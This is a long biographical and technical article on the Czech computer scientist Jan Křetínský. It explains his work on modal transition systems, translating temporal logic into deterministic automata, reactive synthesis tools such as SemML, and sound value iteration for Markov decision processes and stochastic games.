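# Jan Křetínský: career and research in formal verification, from temporal logic to AI-based systems

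## Studies in Brno and two doctorates, to 2014

Jan Křetínský, born in Brno in 1984, is a Czech computer scientist who works on formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. He is a full professor at the Faculty of Informatics of Masaryk University in Brno and, according to his homepage, also an affiliated professor of formal methods for software reliability at the Technical University of Munich (TUM).

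### The basic ideas, with a robot as the example

Suppose a robot must cross a warehouse floor divided into squares and reach a goal square without ever entering a square that holds an obstacle. An engineer can test the robot by letting it drive a thousand times and counting the collisions, but even if there are none, the next run could still end in one. Formal verification starts from a mathematical model of the robot and the floor, together with an exact statement of the requirement. It then either proves that the model meets the requirement or finds a run that violates it. In model checking, an algorithm does this automatically by examining all behaviours of the model. The proof covers only what the model includes, so it does not account for a wet patch on the floor that the model omits.

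The requirement needs a formal language, such as linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. LTL adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". G φ means that φ holds from now on, F φ means that φ holds at some point, X φ means that φ holds in the next step, and φ U ψ means that ψ eventually holds and φ holds until then. The robot's requirement becomes F goal ∧ G ¬obstacle. An engineer might mistakenly write (¬obstacle) U goal, which allows the robot to crash after reaching the goal.

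Verification algorithms usually turn such a formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the robot's infinite run square by square and accepts it if the requirement holds. Three states are enough here: "goal still to come", "goal reached" and "crashed". When the automaton reads a square with an obstacle, it moves to "crashed" and stays there. It accepts exactly those runs on which it eventually stays in "goal reached" forever. The automaton is deterministic because each square leads to exactly one next state.

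If the wheels slip one time in ten, the model becomes a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state a controller chooses an action, and the next state is random, with known probabilities. The controller, also called a strategy or policy, is the rule for which action to take where. Suppose the short route has one square beside a shelf, where a slip causes a collision. A controller that takes this route succeeds with probability 0.9. On the long route, a slip leaves the robot where it was and it can try again, so the probability of success is 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.1² · 0.9 + …, which adds up to 1. Synthesis means constructing the better controller automatically from the requirement, so that it is correct by construction.

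The long route has a run on which the robot slips forever and never arrives, but the probability of this run is zero.

### Three faculties at once

Křetínský studied at three faculties of Masaryk University at the same time. According to the university's *Curriculum Vitae*, he earned three bachelor's degrees in 2007, in computer science (with distinction and the Dean's Prize), mathematics (with distinction), and philosophy and linguistics. He then earned master's degrees in computer science in 2009 (with distinction and the Rector's Prize) and in mathematics in 2010 (with distinction).

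Masaryk University's *prof. Dr. rer. nat. RNDr. Mgr. Bc. Jan Křetínský, Ph.D* lists his theses, whose subjects often cross disciplines. His computer science bachelor's thesis was about the difference between using an expression and mentioning it ("Brno is a city" versus "'Brno' has four letters") in Transparent Intensional Logic, a system for analysing the meaning of natural language. His linguistics thesis was about a mathematical framework for describing language. His mathematics thesis was about a logic over infinite words and trees, and the robot's automaton reads infinite words. His master's theses were on probabilistic logics in computer science and modal transition systems in mathematics, and both subjects led to research papers.

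He gave his reasons in a faculty interview published by Petrovičová, *MU's multi-graduate directs research in the field of verification*. After high school he was unsure what he wanted, did not like to miss anything and wanted a broader view. His model was Noam Chomsky, whose formal grammars influenced early computer science. Křetínský argued that Chomsky would probably not have come up with grammars as a pure mathematician, and that many of his results needed more mathematics than a pure linguist would have had. Křetínský estimated that studying three programmes took "two and a bit times" the effort of one. The university's information system helped by letting him transfer credits between faculties. He stopped studying philosophy after the bachelor's degree, and said of its job market, "how many good philosophers does Europe need? Two? Three?"

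Křetínský chose verification more because of Antonín Kučera, a professor at the faculty whom he met during his studies, than because of the subject itself. Their collaboration came naturally. He told Petrovičová that he might be doing something very different today if someone else had come along at that moment.

### Probabilistic logic and games against the clock

His first paper, *The Satisfiability Problem for Probabilistic CTL*, appeared in 2008, while he was still a master's student. He wrote it with Kučera, Tomáš Brázdil and Vojtěch Forejt. Unlike LTL, computation tree logic (CTL) has formulas that can refer to "every run" and "some run" from a given state. Brázdil supervised his master's thesis in computer science, *Fundamental Properties of Probabilistic Branching-Time Logics* (Křetínský, 2009), which builds partly on the 2008 paper. It studies what happens when "with probability one"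 replaces "on every run" and "with probability above zero" replaces "on some run". These replacements can change whether a statement is true. On the slipping robot's long route, not every run reaches the goal, but the robot reaches it with probability one.

A formula is satisfiable if some system could make it true. If none could, the requirement it expresses contradicts itself. The thesis deals with whether an algorithm can decide satisfiability for the probabilistic logics, how much computation this takes, and whether systems of axioms exist for these logics.

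The second line of work with Kučera and Brázdil dealt with continuous time. In the robot example time advances in steps, but a machine part can fail at any moment. *Verification of Discrete- and Continuous-Time Non-Deterministic Markovian Systems* (Křetínský, 2013) sets out the standard model, in which a system leaves state s within time t with probability 1 − e^(−R(s)·t), where R(s) is the rate of that state. A part with a failure rate of 0.1 per hour thus fails within ten hours with probability 1 − e^(−1), about 63 per cent. Researchers had traditionally asked about long-run averages, such as whether a service is available 98 per cent of the time, but a user can learn little from such an average about the chance of an outage today.

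In *Continuous-Time Stochastic Games with Time-Bounded Reachability* (2009, extended for a journal in 2013), Křetínský, Kučera, Brázdil, Forejt and Jan Krčál studied games in which one player tries to bring a system to a target state before a deadline. This player controls the machine, and the opponent represents everything in its surroundings that nobody controls. The first player needs a strategy that works whatever the opponent does. Treating the surroundings as an opponent is pessimistic, but it means engineers don't have to guess probabilities for inputs that nobody has measured.

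### Aalborg and modal transition systems

Křetínský's family pushed him to go abroad during his master's studies. He told Petrovičová that he did not much want to, so he limited it to an Erasmus exchange at Aalborg University in Denmark. He spent one semester there in 2009 and returned for a month in 2011, according to Masaryk University. He chose Aalborg because of Jiří Srba, and Kim Guldstrand Larsen introduced him to modal transition systems, which Larsen and Bent Thomsen had invented in 1988.

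A modal transition system is a specification in the form of a diagram of states and labelled arrows. A "must" arrow marks behaviour that every finished product has to offer, and a "may" arrow marks behaviour that it is free to offer or leave out. Every must is also a may, since whatever is required is allowed. Křetínský (2014), in *Modal Transition Systems*, uses a coffee machine as his example:

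- In the idle state the machine may clean itself, and it may accept a coin.
- After a coin it must offer coffee, and it may offer tea.

A machine that accepts coins, always offers both drinks and cleans itself after every second drink is a correct implementation. A machine that never accepts a coin is also correct, because no action is required in the idle state. A machine that takes the coin but offers only tea is incorrect.

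Different parties can write separate specifications and then combine them. In TUM's student project sheet *A Tool for Modal Transition Systems*, the owner of a vending machine requires it to accept a coin and does not care what comes out, while the customer requires only that coffee be available if the machine accepts a coin. The most general specification that satisfies both has must transitions for the coin and coffee and a may transition for tea.

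Designers tighten a loose specification in steps, and at each step they need to know whether the new version S still satisfies the old version T. Under *modal refinement*, which compares the diagrams step by step, S may allow only what T allows and must require everything T requires, and the same must hold for the states that the matching arrows lead to. *Thorough refinement* instead requires every implementation of S to be an implementation of T, which is what designers actually want to know.

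Modal refinement always implies thorough refinement, but the converse fails, as a very small example in the dissertation shows. Specification S allows a robot one step, after which it may take another. Specification T allows a step into either of two states, one where the robot must stop and one where it must take a second step. Any robot either can take a second step or cannot, so every implementation of S also fits T, and S thoroughly refines T. Modal refinement fails because it compares the specifications step by step, and after the first step S still allows both options while each of T's two states allows only one.

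*Checking Thorough Refinement on Modal Transition Systems Is EXPTIME-Complete* (Beneš, Křetínský, Larsen and Srba, 2009) closed the gap that earlier work had left between the known lower and upper bounds on the difficulty of checking thorough refinement. EXPTIME-complete means that an algorithm can solve the problem in time exponential in the size of the diagrams, and that every other problem solvable in exponential time reduces to this one. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. Checking modal refinement, by contrast, takes only polynomial time.

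The four authors gave a direct algorithm for the upper bound. For the lower bound, they used the alternating linear bounded automaton, a type of abstract computer for which deciding whether it accepts an input is EXPTIME-complete. They built two specifications, L and R, from such a machine and its input. The implementations of L include encodings of all computations of the machine on that input, while those of R encode only computations that contain an error or end in rejection. The encoding of an accepting computation is therefore an implementation of L but not of R, and L fails to refine R thoroughly exactly when the machine accepts.

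The result is less of an obstacle in practice because a tool can run the faster modal check first and trust a "yes". If T is deterministic, meaning that no state has two arrows with the same label, modal and thorough refinement coincide, so the modal check is enough. But the problem stays just as hard when S is deterministic and of a fixed size, as Beneš, Křetínský and colleagues (2012) showed in *EXPTIME-Completeness of Thorough Refinement on Modal Transition Systems*. Křetínský (2017) later surveyed the formalism in *30 Years of Modal Transition Systems*, for a volume in honour of Larsen's sixtieth birthday.

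### Why there were two dissertations

Everyone told him that he needed Western experience for a doctorate. He worked at TUM from 2009 to 2013 while remaining a doctoral student in Brno. The first plan was a single doctorate under joint supervision, but the administration was so complicated that, as he told Petrovičová, "it was easier to write two dissertations". In the acknowledgements of the second, he thanks Kučera and Brázdil for teaching him that "more is always more", including the number of PhD theses.

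He submitted the Munich dissertation, on Markovian systems in discrete and continuous time, on 10 July 2013, and the faculty accepted it on 19 October. Křetínský names Javier Esparza as his advisor there, and Esparza examined the thesis with Joost-Pieter Katoen of RWTH Aachen. The discrete-time half contains a new way of translating LTL into automata, which began with a 2012 paper with Esparza. The continuous-time half returns to the problem of deadlines and extends it to components whose environment is unknown or only partly known. An engineer can assume certain guarantees about the rest of the system, without seeing its code, and derive from them how likely the component is to reach a given state in time. Křetínský describes this as the first such method for continuous-time probabilistic systems.

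Křetínský submitted his Brno dissertation, *Modal Transition Systems: Extensions and Analysis*, on 30 April 2014 and defended it on 19 September, with Kučera as supervisor and Katoen and Andrzej Wąsowski as readers. Much of it addresses the complaint that "may" and "must" transitions cannot express some requirements precisely enough. For example, a traffic light may go from green either straight to red or through yellow, depending on the country. The plain formalism also allows a light that stays green forever and one that shows yellow only sometimes. Křetínský and his co-authors therefore added conditions such as "exactly one of these two" and parameters that fix a choice once for the whole product. These additions make refinement harder to check, at least in theory. In experiments on random systems of the largest size tested, the check took 2.2 seconds on average without parameters and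 3.7 seconds with five.

The thesis also corrects an error in a method and tool that other researchers had published for deciding whether a specification has an implementation that never gets stuck and satisfies a given LTL formula. Křetínský gives a counterexample, small enough to check by eye, for which both the method and the tool report an implementation although none exists. The problem's complexity is doubly exponential, far higher than the faulty method would have implied.

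Křetínský's two doctoral theses are on neighbouring subjects, but Katoen (2014), who examined both, confirmed in *Review of the dissertation, entitled 'Modal Transition Systems'* that they do not overlap. The Munich thesis is entirely about stochastic systems, which the Brno thesis does not cover. The lists of attached papers support this, though both include work on translating LTL into automata. Katoen gave the Brno dissertation an A and called the publication record "truly exceptional" for a PhD student; Křetínský counted 25 papers by then. When Křetínský defended that dissertation, he had already been a postdoctoral researcher in Austria for a year.

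## Turning temporal logic into automata: the work with Javier Esparza, from 2012

Křetínský and Javier Esparza, his advisor in Munich, wrote together on how to turn an LTL formula into a small deterministic automaton, a problem Křetínský has worked on ever since. Salomon Sickert, also at TUM, joined them later.

For many formulas it is easier to build a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several next states for the same input and accepts a run if at least one sequence of choices works. That is good enough for checking a system without probabilities, but not for an MDP. Take the requirement X heads ∨ X tails, "the next toss is heads or the next toss is tails". A nondeterministic automaton can guess the side first and check it afterwards, and on every run one of the guesses is right. In an MDP, it has to choose a side before the toss, so either guess is right with probability ½, although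 the requirement holds with probability 1. In a game it is worse, because an opponent who sees the guess can do the opposite.

The standard way to translate a formula into a deterministic automaton has two stages. A translator first builds a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. A procedure that Shmuel Safra published in 1988 then makes this automaton deterministic. Because the procedure works for every Büchi automaton, it doesn't exploit the structure of the formula. The first stage can produce about 2ⁿ states from a formula of length n, and the second can add another exponential. No translation can avoid this double exponential in the worst case, but many useful formulas have much smaller automata.

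Fairness conditions are an example. The formula GF a → GF b, where GF means "infinitely often", requires that a process which makes requests infinitely often is also served infinitely often. In *Deterministic Automata for the (F,G)-fragment of LTL*, Křetínský and Esparza (2012) tested a conjunction of three such conditions. The tool ltl2dstar, which uses an optimised version of Safra's procedure, took more than a day and produced 1,304,706 states. Their method took three minutes and produced 1,560 states.

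### Formulas as states

Safra's procedure produces an automaton whose states are trees of sets of states of the earlier automaton, and it is hard to see how each tree relates to the formula. Křetínský and Esparza instead let each state record the formula that the rest of the run still has to satisfy.

Take F a ∧ F b, "a at some point and b at some point". F a means "a now, or F a from the next step on", so the formula unfolds to (a ∨ X F a) ∧ (b ∨ X F b). Suppose the automaton reads an input where a is true and b is false. The first bracket is settled, and the second leaves F b for the next step, so the next state is F b. The whole automaton has four states:

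- F a ∧ F b, the initial state;
- F b, after a alone;
- F a, after b alone;
- true, after both, in either order or together.

The automaton accepts if it reaches "true". Two histories that leave logically equivalent formulas lead to the same state, which accounts for much of the reduction in the automaton's size.

This is not enough for requirements that recur forever. GF b stays GF b whatever the automaton reads, so the formula in the state doesn't show whether b keeps happening. The same is true of F(G a ∨ G b), "from some point on a always holds, or b always holds". No finite part of a run can fulfil or refute it. Křetínský and Esparza therefore moved the guess from the automaton's steps, which stay deterministic, into its acceptance condition. The automaton also stores the last input. For F(G a ∨ G b), it accepts if, from some point on, every input contains a or every input contains b.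 In general, the condition covers all sets of subformulas that might hold in the long run, and for each set it checks whether the F-formulas come true infinitely often and the G-formulas hold from some point on.

This explains the 1,560 states. With three fairness conditions, the remaining formula never changes, so the automaton only has to remember the last input. Six propositions give 2⁶ = 64 possible inputs, and the initial state brings the total to 65 states. This automaton has a *generalised Rabin condition*, which combines requirements that some states be visited infinitely often and others only finitely often. Converting it to the standard Rabin form that existing tools worked with multiplied the number of states by 24, from 65 to 1,560.

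The gain was smaller for other formulas. For F a ∧ F b, the first version of the construction gave eight states, and only an extra merging step reduced them to four, the same number ltl2dstar found. The method also covered only formulas built from F and G, and Křetínský and Esparza showed why it would not simply extend to U. For example, GF(a ∧ (b U c)) holds on a run that forever repeats the inputs "a and b", "c", "nothing", but fails on one that repeats "a and b", "nothing", "c", because b stops before c arrives. Both runs visit the same states infinitely often, so no condition on those states can distinguish them.

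### From two operators to the whole logic

*Effective Translation of LTL to Deterministic Rabin Automata* (2013), by Tomáš Babiak, František Blahoudek, Mojmír Křetínský and Jan Strejček, used a different method to go beyond the fragment with F and G, and describes its construction as inspired by the 2012 paper. In the same year Jan Křetínský, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Andreas Gaiser showed that probabilistic model checking can use generalised Rabin conditions directly, which avoids the multiplication by 24.

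*From LTL to Deterministic Automata* (Esparza and Křetínský, 2014) then covered all of LTL without Safra's procedure. A main automaton tracks the remaining formula, as in the example with F a ∧ F b. For each subformula G ψ, a further automaton runs alongside it and checks whether ψ holds from some point on. At every step, this automaton puts a new token on its initial state and moves all older tokens according to the input. The token from step i tracks what remains to be satisfied for ψ to hold at step i, and it succeeds when nothing remains. So ψ holds from some point on exactly when all but finitely many tokens succeed.

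The number of tokens grows without limit, but there are only finitely many states. Two tokens that meet on a state move together from then on, so the automaton only needs to store which states hold tokens and how these rank by age. Esparza and Křetínský compare the tokens to companies, with the senior one buying the junior one when they meet. They called this a Mojmir automaton, after Křetínský's father, the co-author of the 2013 paper.

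The acceptance condition again contains the guess, which is now about which G-subformulas hold in the long run. If acceptance depends on transitions instead of states, the automaton for the three fairness conditions shrinks to a single state. All the complexity is then in the acceptance condition, so the state count alone makes the automaton look simpler than it is. In the conference version, the theorem that combines the automata lacked some of its conditions. Sickert helped correct the theorem and its proof.

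In 2016, Sickert, Esparza, Stefan Jaax and Křetínský published a direct translation of LTL into *limit-deterministic* Büchi automata, which brought back a little guessing. Such an automaton has a first part without accepting states and a second part that is deterministic, and it must jump from the first to the second to accept. The first part can be made deterministic as well, which leaves the jump as the only guess. This does no harm in an MDP, because the automaton can delay the jump until the run has settled into its long-term behaviour. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024), by other researchers, uses the translation to study equations for the probability that a controller satisfies an LTL formula.

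In a game, however, the jump causes harm, because an opponent can wait for it and then change behaviour. Esparza, Křetínský, Raskin and Sickert (2017) removed this last guess too in *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata*. A parity automaton attaches a number to each transition and accepts or rejects depending on whether the dominant number among those that recur forever is even or odd. Good algorithms exist for games with this kind of condition.

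By then there was a separate construction for each kind of automaton. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) derived translations into three kinds from a single statement about logic, called the Master Theorem. The theorem relies on a distinction between two types of operator. F and U require something to happen, and a finite part of a run can fulfil them. The other type consists of G and the "weak until" W, which is like U but doesn't require the awaited event to happen. Any violation of G or W occurs within a finite part of a run. Formulas with only one type of operator are easy to translate, and the difficulty comes from nesting the two types.

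Suppose a lamp must always be on until the next parcel arrives, written G(lamp U parcel). The automaton guesses that "lamp U parcel" comes true infinitely often. If the guess is right, parcels keep arriving, and the automaton only has to check the easier formula G(lamp W parcel), which fails the moment the lamp is off and there is no parcel. It checks the guess separately by waiting for "lamp U parcel" to come true and then starting again. If the lamp stays on forever and no parcel ever comes, the easier formula holds but the guess is wrong, so the automaton rejects.

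In general, a run satisfies a formula φ exactly when there is a set X of its F- and U-type subformulas and a set Y of its G- and W-type subformulas such that:

1. from some step on, the run satisfies what remains of φ, simplified on the assumption that the formulas in X recur forever and the others of their type never hold again;
2. every formula in X holds infinitely often, assuming Y is right;
3. every formula in Y holds from some step on, assuming X is right.

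The second and third conditions look circular, but each check relies only on guesses about smaller subformulas, so the chain comes to an end.

The theorem gives automata of asymptotically optimal size: doubly exponential for deterministic Rabin and limit-deterministic automata, and singly exponential for nondeterministic ones. For the earlier deterministic Rabin translations of full LTL, the team had proved only a triply exponential bound. In practice the new automata were about as large as the old ones, so the advance was mainly in theory and simplicity. Esparza and colleagues wrote that the paper "successfully finishes the journey" begun in 2012. The full version appeared in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2020.

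Křetínský describes his share of the work in the curriculum vitae published by Masaryk University. He writes that he suggested, worked out and wrote the whole 2012 paper except for the introduction. He claims credit for the 2016 paper's main approach, its use in probabilistic model checking and the proof that this use is correct. He describes the 2020 article as the outcome of a "completely new approach" that he designed from 2012 on and then improved with his co-authors.

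The first version of the software tool Rabinizer implemented the 2012 method. Křetínský released Rabinizer 4 with Tobias Meggendorfer, Sickert and Christopher Ziegler in 2018. That year, he, Meggendorfer and Sickert also released Owl, a library for LTL and automata.

### Synthesis as a game

Small deterministic automata made it practical to synthesize a system from an LTL formula alone, which had long been a goal. The algorithm treats synthesis as a game between the system and its environment. In each step, the environment sets its propositions, such as whether a request r arrives, and then the system sets its own, such as whether it gives a grant g. The system wins if the resulting infinite sequence satisfies the formula.

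The formula G(r ⇔ X g) requires the system to give a grant exactly one step after each request. The system can do this by remembering whether a request came in the previous step, so the formula is *realizable*. G(g ⇔ X r) requires the system to give a grant exactly one step before each request. No system can satisfy this formula, because the environment can always withhold a request after a grant or send one when there was no grant.

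The problem is 2-EXPTIME-complete, which means that the time needed can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, already more than four billion for n = 5. The usual method turns the formula into a deterministic parity automaton, which can be doubly exponential in size, and uses it as the board for the game. Strix, a tool by Philipp Meyer, Sickert and Michael Luttenberger based on the Rabinizer and Owl translations, won the LTL tracks of the annual synthesis competition SYNTCOMP from 2018 until it stopped taking part in 2023.

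Strix builds the board piece by piece and stops once it has found a winner. The choice of which piece to build next matters a great deal, and the formulas in the states can also guide that choice. In *SemML*, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025) call these formulas the *semantic labelling* and give the example ¬a ∨ GF(a ∧ X b). The system can satisfy this formula at once by making a false in the first step. Otherwise it must produce a followed by b infinitely often. The label shows that the first option is easier, whereas the two moves look alike in an automaton from Safra's procedure.

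The labelling went unused for years. In 2019 Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Alexander Manta tried a simple score called *trueness*, the share of truth assignments that make a formula true if one ignores time. It is 75 per cent for a ∨ b and 25 per cent for a ∧ b. Its weakness is that it counts a formula such as X X ψ as a single unknown, however hard ψ is. Strix uses a variant of trueness. Křetínský had been applying machine learning to MDPs since 2014, and in 2023 a team around him trained a model to recognise winning moves from the labels. They did not yet have a competitive synthesis tool that used the model.

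### SemML: learning where to look

SemML, short for "semantic-labelling-based machine learning", closed that gap. When it tries to show that the system can win, it proceeds as follows:

1. For each position where the environment moves, it builds all the next positions, because the system must be able to cope with every one of them.
2. For each position where the system moves, it builds only the next position that the learned model ranks highest.
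3. When no required position is missing, an ordinary game solver looks for a winning strategy and counts everything unbuilt as lost for the system.
4. If the solver finds none, SemML goes back to some of the positions, adds the next-best moves and tries again.

It alternates this with the same search on behalf of the environment. A strategy that wins even when every unbuilt position counts as lost also wins in the full game, so the answer is correct however bad the model's guidance was. Bad guidance does slow SemML down, sometimes so much that it runs out of time, and if the guidance is always bad, SemML ends up building the full game.

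The model must also be fast, since SemML consults it hundreds of times per second. Larger models predicted the better move more accurately but took so long that the tool solved fewer problems. The final version therefore consists of 15 decision trees for each type of position, each only two levels deep. Křetínský and colleagues trained it on the games for 1,000 artificial formulas and kept the competition's problems out of the training data.

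A preliminary version of SemML won the SYNTCOMP realizability track in 2024, where a tool only has to decide whether a suitable system exists. Strix was no longer competing, but when the SemML team ran both tools on that year's problems, SemML solved 1,000 and Strix solved 978. Machine learning contributed little to this lead, since SemML still solved 999 with Strix's hand-written score in place of the learned model. Most of the gain came from conventional improvements such as merging equivalent positions, which cut the game for one problem from 19 million states to 60,000. The model helped more on 200 large artificial formulas similar to its training data, where SemML solved 83 with it and 67 without it, compared with 30 for Strix.

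In 2025 SemML came second in the realizability track, behind ltlsynt, a tool from the Spot project. According to Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), in *SemML 2.0*, some new problems had triggered a crash that was trivial to fix. The first SemML had also been weak at the synthesis proper, which means delivering the winning strategy in a usable form. This can be a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine that produces an output for each input, or a logic circuit. Version 2.0, funded in part by Křetínský's European Research Council grant, improved this part most. Its authors ran it on the 1,585 problems of SYNTCOMP 2025, with 30 minutes for each:

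| Tool | Realizability | Mealy machines | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | – | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

SemML's lead over Strix, 45 circuits or 77 Mealy machines, is large because only about 530 of the problems could separate the tools. Of the rest, all the tools solved 924 in under ten seconds and none solved the other 128. SemML is slower on easy problems because it first has to start up and load its models. Averaged over all circuit tasks, it took more than twice as long as Strix, but it was about 2.6 times as fast on those where at least one of the two needed over 30 seconds.

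The competition also scores solutions by size, giving 2 points to the smallest known solution and 1 point to one ten times as large. SemML's Mealy machines averaged 1.92 against 1.70 for Strix, but its circuits scored slightly lower than Strix's, at 1.82 against 1.85. A faster setting raised the number of circuits to 1,392 but lowered their average score to 1.59.

Ltlsynt solved 43 realizability problems that SemML did not. In some, such as variants of arbiters, which share out access to a resource, a tool has to build the entire game, so guidance on where to look doesn't help. In others, each output has to copy an input. Ltlsynt detects this in the formula and answers without building an automaton, while SemML starts building an enormous one and runs out of time.

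## Austria and Munich: machine learning enters verification, 2013 to 2022

From 2013 to 2015 Křetínský was an independent postdoctoral researcher (IST Fellow) at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (IST Austria). According to Masaryk University, his hosts were Thomas Henzinger and Krishnendu Chatterjee, with whom he had already written on generalised Rabin conditions. He returned to TUM in 2015 as a tenure-track assistant professor. In 2019 he obtained his habilitation, the qualification for a professorship, at Masaryk University, and in 2021 TUM gave him tenure at W3, the highest German professorial grade.

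In Austria, Křetínský started using machine learning to verify Markov decision processes (MDPs). In his habilitation thesis, *Modern Probabilistic Verification* (2018), he argues that imprecise techniques such as simulation and learning can speed up exact verification without weakening its results. These techniques are used only to choose where to compute, and a separate argument guarantees that the answer is correct. SemML later took the same approach.

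### When to stop computing

The *value* of a state is the highest probability with which any controller can reach the goal from there. Linear programming computes it exactly, but is often slow for models with more than a few thousand states. PRISM, the most widely used probabilistic model checker, therefore uses value iteration by default. This method starts with an estimate of 1 for the goal and 0 for every other state. It then repeatedly replaces each state's estimate with the average of the estimates for its possible next states, weighted by their probabilities under the best action. The estimates rise towards the true values but may never reach them.

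For a long time nobody had a sound rule for when to stop value iteration. Tools stopped when the computed probabilities hardly changed, but the result can then be far from the true value. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor reaches the goal with probability 0.0001 in each step, crashes with probability 0.0001 and otherwise stays where it is. Its true chance of reaching the goal is ½. Value iteration moves from 0 to 0.0001 in the first step, so a tool that stops at changes below 0.001 reports 0.0001.

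The remedy is to compute a second sequence that starts at 1 and comes down. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the error is never larger than the gap between them. In the example, the second sequence begins 1, 0.9999, and the gap falls below 0.001 only after about 34,500 steps. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014), by Křetínský and seven co-authors including Brázdil and Chatterjee, introduced this stopping rule for general MDPs. Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege discovered it independently and published it in parallel.

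The difficulty is that the upper sequence can get stuck. Suppose the robot in state s can wait, which leaves it in s, or drive, which takes it to the goal or to a dead end with probability ½ each. The true value is ½, since waiting achieves nothing. The update rule is

v(s) = max(v(s), ½),

where the first term belongs to waiting and the second to driving. The lower bound goes from 0 to ½ and stays there. The upper bound starts at 1, and max(1, ½) is 1 again, so it never moves. Every number from ½ to 1 solves the equation, and the true value is the smallest solution. The same happens with longer loops. In the 2014 paper's own example, two states lead to each other, and each keeps the other's upper bound at 1.

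Such a loop is an *end component*, a set of states in which a controller can remain forever. The repair merges all its states into one and deletes the actions that stay inside. This leaves the values unchanged, because a controller can get from any state of the component to any other with probability 1. In the example, only driving remains, and the next update brings the upper bound down to ½. The merged state has value 1 if the component contains the goal, and 0 if the component has neither a goal nor a way out. In his curriculum vitae, Křetínský writes that he suggested the paper's topic and designed and proved this transformation.

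### Simulations that pick the states

One could find all end components in advance, but only by building the whole model, which may have many millions of states. Brázdil and colleagues avoid this by building it piece by piece:

1. A simulation starts in the initial state and always takes the action with the highest upper bound. Chance picks the next state, until the run reaches the goal or a dead end.
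2. If the run goes on for too long, the algorithm searches the states it has seen for end components and merges them.
3. It goes back along the run and updates both bounds for each action taken.
4. It starts again, and stops when the two bounds for the initial state differ by less than ε.

Taking the action with the highest upper bound is useful whether or not the action is as good as that bound. If it is, its lower bound will rise, and if it isn't, its upper bound will fall. For example, once simulations have established that one route succeeds with probability at least 0.9 and another with at most 0.6, the algorithm never takes the second route again, so it never builds the states further along it. Unvisited states keep the bounds 0 and 1, which are uninformative but correct, so skipping them cannot make the result wrong.

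The authors compared their implementation with PRISM on four existing benchmark models. These are the times for the largest version of each model, with simulations that move to the next state whose bounds are furthest apart:

| Model | States | PRISM | Guided simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf | 5,477,150 | 303.8 s | 3.89 s |
| wlan | 5,007,548 | 82.9 s | 0.43 s |
| firewire | 19,213,802 | 245.4 s | 7.90 s |
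| mer | 26,583,064 | 250.7 s | 2.41 s |

On average, the algorithm visited about a thousandth of the states. The way the simulations chose the next state also affected the running time. When they drew it at random, "mer" took 67.3 seconds with one probability set to 0.0001, because random runs seldom include rare events. The method is useful when a small part of the model determines the answer, but if the bounds depend on most of the states, it has to visit most of them.

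The paper also treats systems whose probabilities nobody knows, so that the algorithm can only run them and watch. It then needs limits on the number of states and actions and on the smallest probability in the system. A single observation of where an action leads says little, so the algorithm collects m of them before it changes a bound, with

m = ln(6N(1 + N/ε̄)/δ) / (2ε̄²).

Here N is the number of states times the number of actions, ε̄ is the precision of the estimates and δ is the permitted probability of error. For N = 1,000, ε̄ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this is about 113,000 observations for one update. The algorithm also uses statistics to recognise end components. If a run stays among the same states for long enough, those states very probably form an end component. The bounds are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm was the first statistical method for MDPs that could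 handle goals without a deadline, but the paper includes no experimental test of it.

Křetínský continued this work with Henzinger, Przemysław Daca and Tatjana Petrov. Their first paper on it appeared in 2016, according to IST Austria's publication list. Their statistical method for Markov chains, which are MDPs without choices, requires only the smallest probability in the chain, not the number of states.

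### Corrections and games

The 2014 paper is the most cited of the ten that Křetínský selected for his curriculum vitae, but it contained errors. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, with Tobias Meggendorfer as an additional author, rewrote it almost completely in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which the journal *TheoretiCS* published in 2025. One of the old proofs treated dependent random events as independent and supported a false statement, that the algorithm eventually follows an ε-optimal controller. The authors found a similar mistake in the earlier reinforcement learning work from which they had taken the method.

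A small example shows why the statement is false. Action a leads to the goal or a dead end with probability ½ each. Action b leads to the dead end with probability 0.29 and otherwise back to the start. With ε = 0.01, the upper bound for b falls from 1 to 0.71 and then to 0.71², about 0.504. This is within ε of the lower bound of 0.5, so the algorithm stops with the right value. But b still has the highest upper bound, and a controller that always takes b is certain to end in the dead end. The controller has to take the action with the highest lower bound instead.

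The new version contains no experiments and refers to tools such as PET, which Křetínský's group developed from these ideas and entered in an international tool comparison in 2019, 2020 and 2023. Several model checkers now include the stopping rule, and other researchers have since found more ways to make value iteration reliable.

Křetínský's own group extended the rule to stochastic games, where simply merging loops no longer works. The opponent can refuse to move from one state of a loop to another, so the states may have different values. In 2018 Křetínský, Maximilian Weininger and colleagues solved this for games in which players take turns by splitting loops into smaller parts. In 2023 Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger published a general framework that also covers other objectives.

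Games in which both players move at the same time did not get a stopping criterion until 2025, in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025) illustrate the difficulty with a snowball fight. One player is hiding and wants to run home dry, and the other has a single snowball. The first player gets wet if they run while the opponent throws. If they run with probability ε in each round, their chance of getting home dry is 1 − ε. A smaller ε is always better, but with ε = 0 they hide forever. The value of the game is therefore 1, but no strategy achieves it, so the solution for turn-based games, which relies on optimal strategies, does not carry over directly.

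Grobelna and colleagues found a valid rule for when a tool may stop by analysing how end components nest inside one another. Two earlier attempts had failed. One could produce "upper bounds" below the true value. The other, *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019), which Křetínský had co-written, gave upper bounds that do not converge if the game contains end components. Even with the new rule, the number of steps is still doubly exponential in the worst case.

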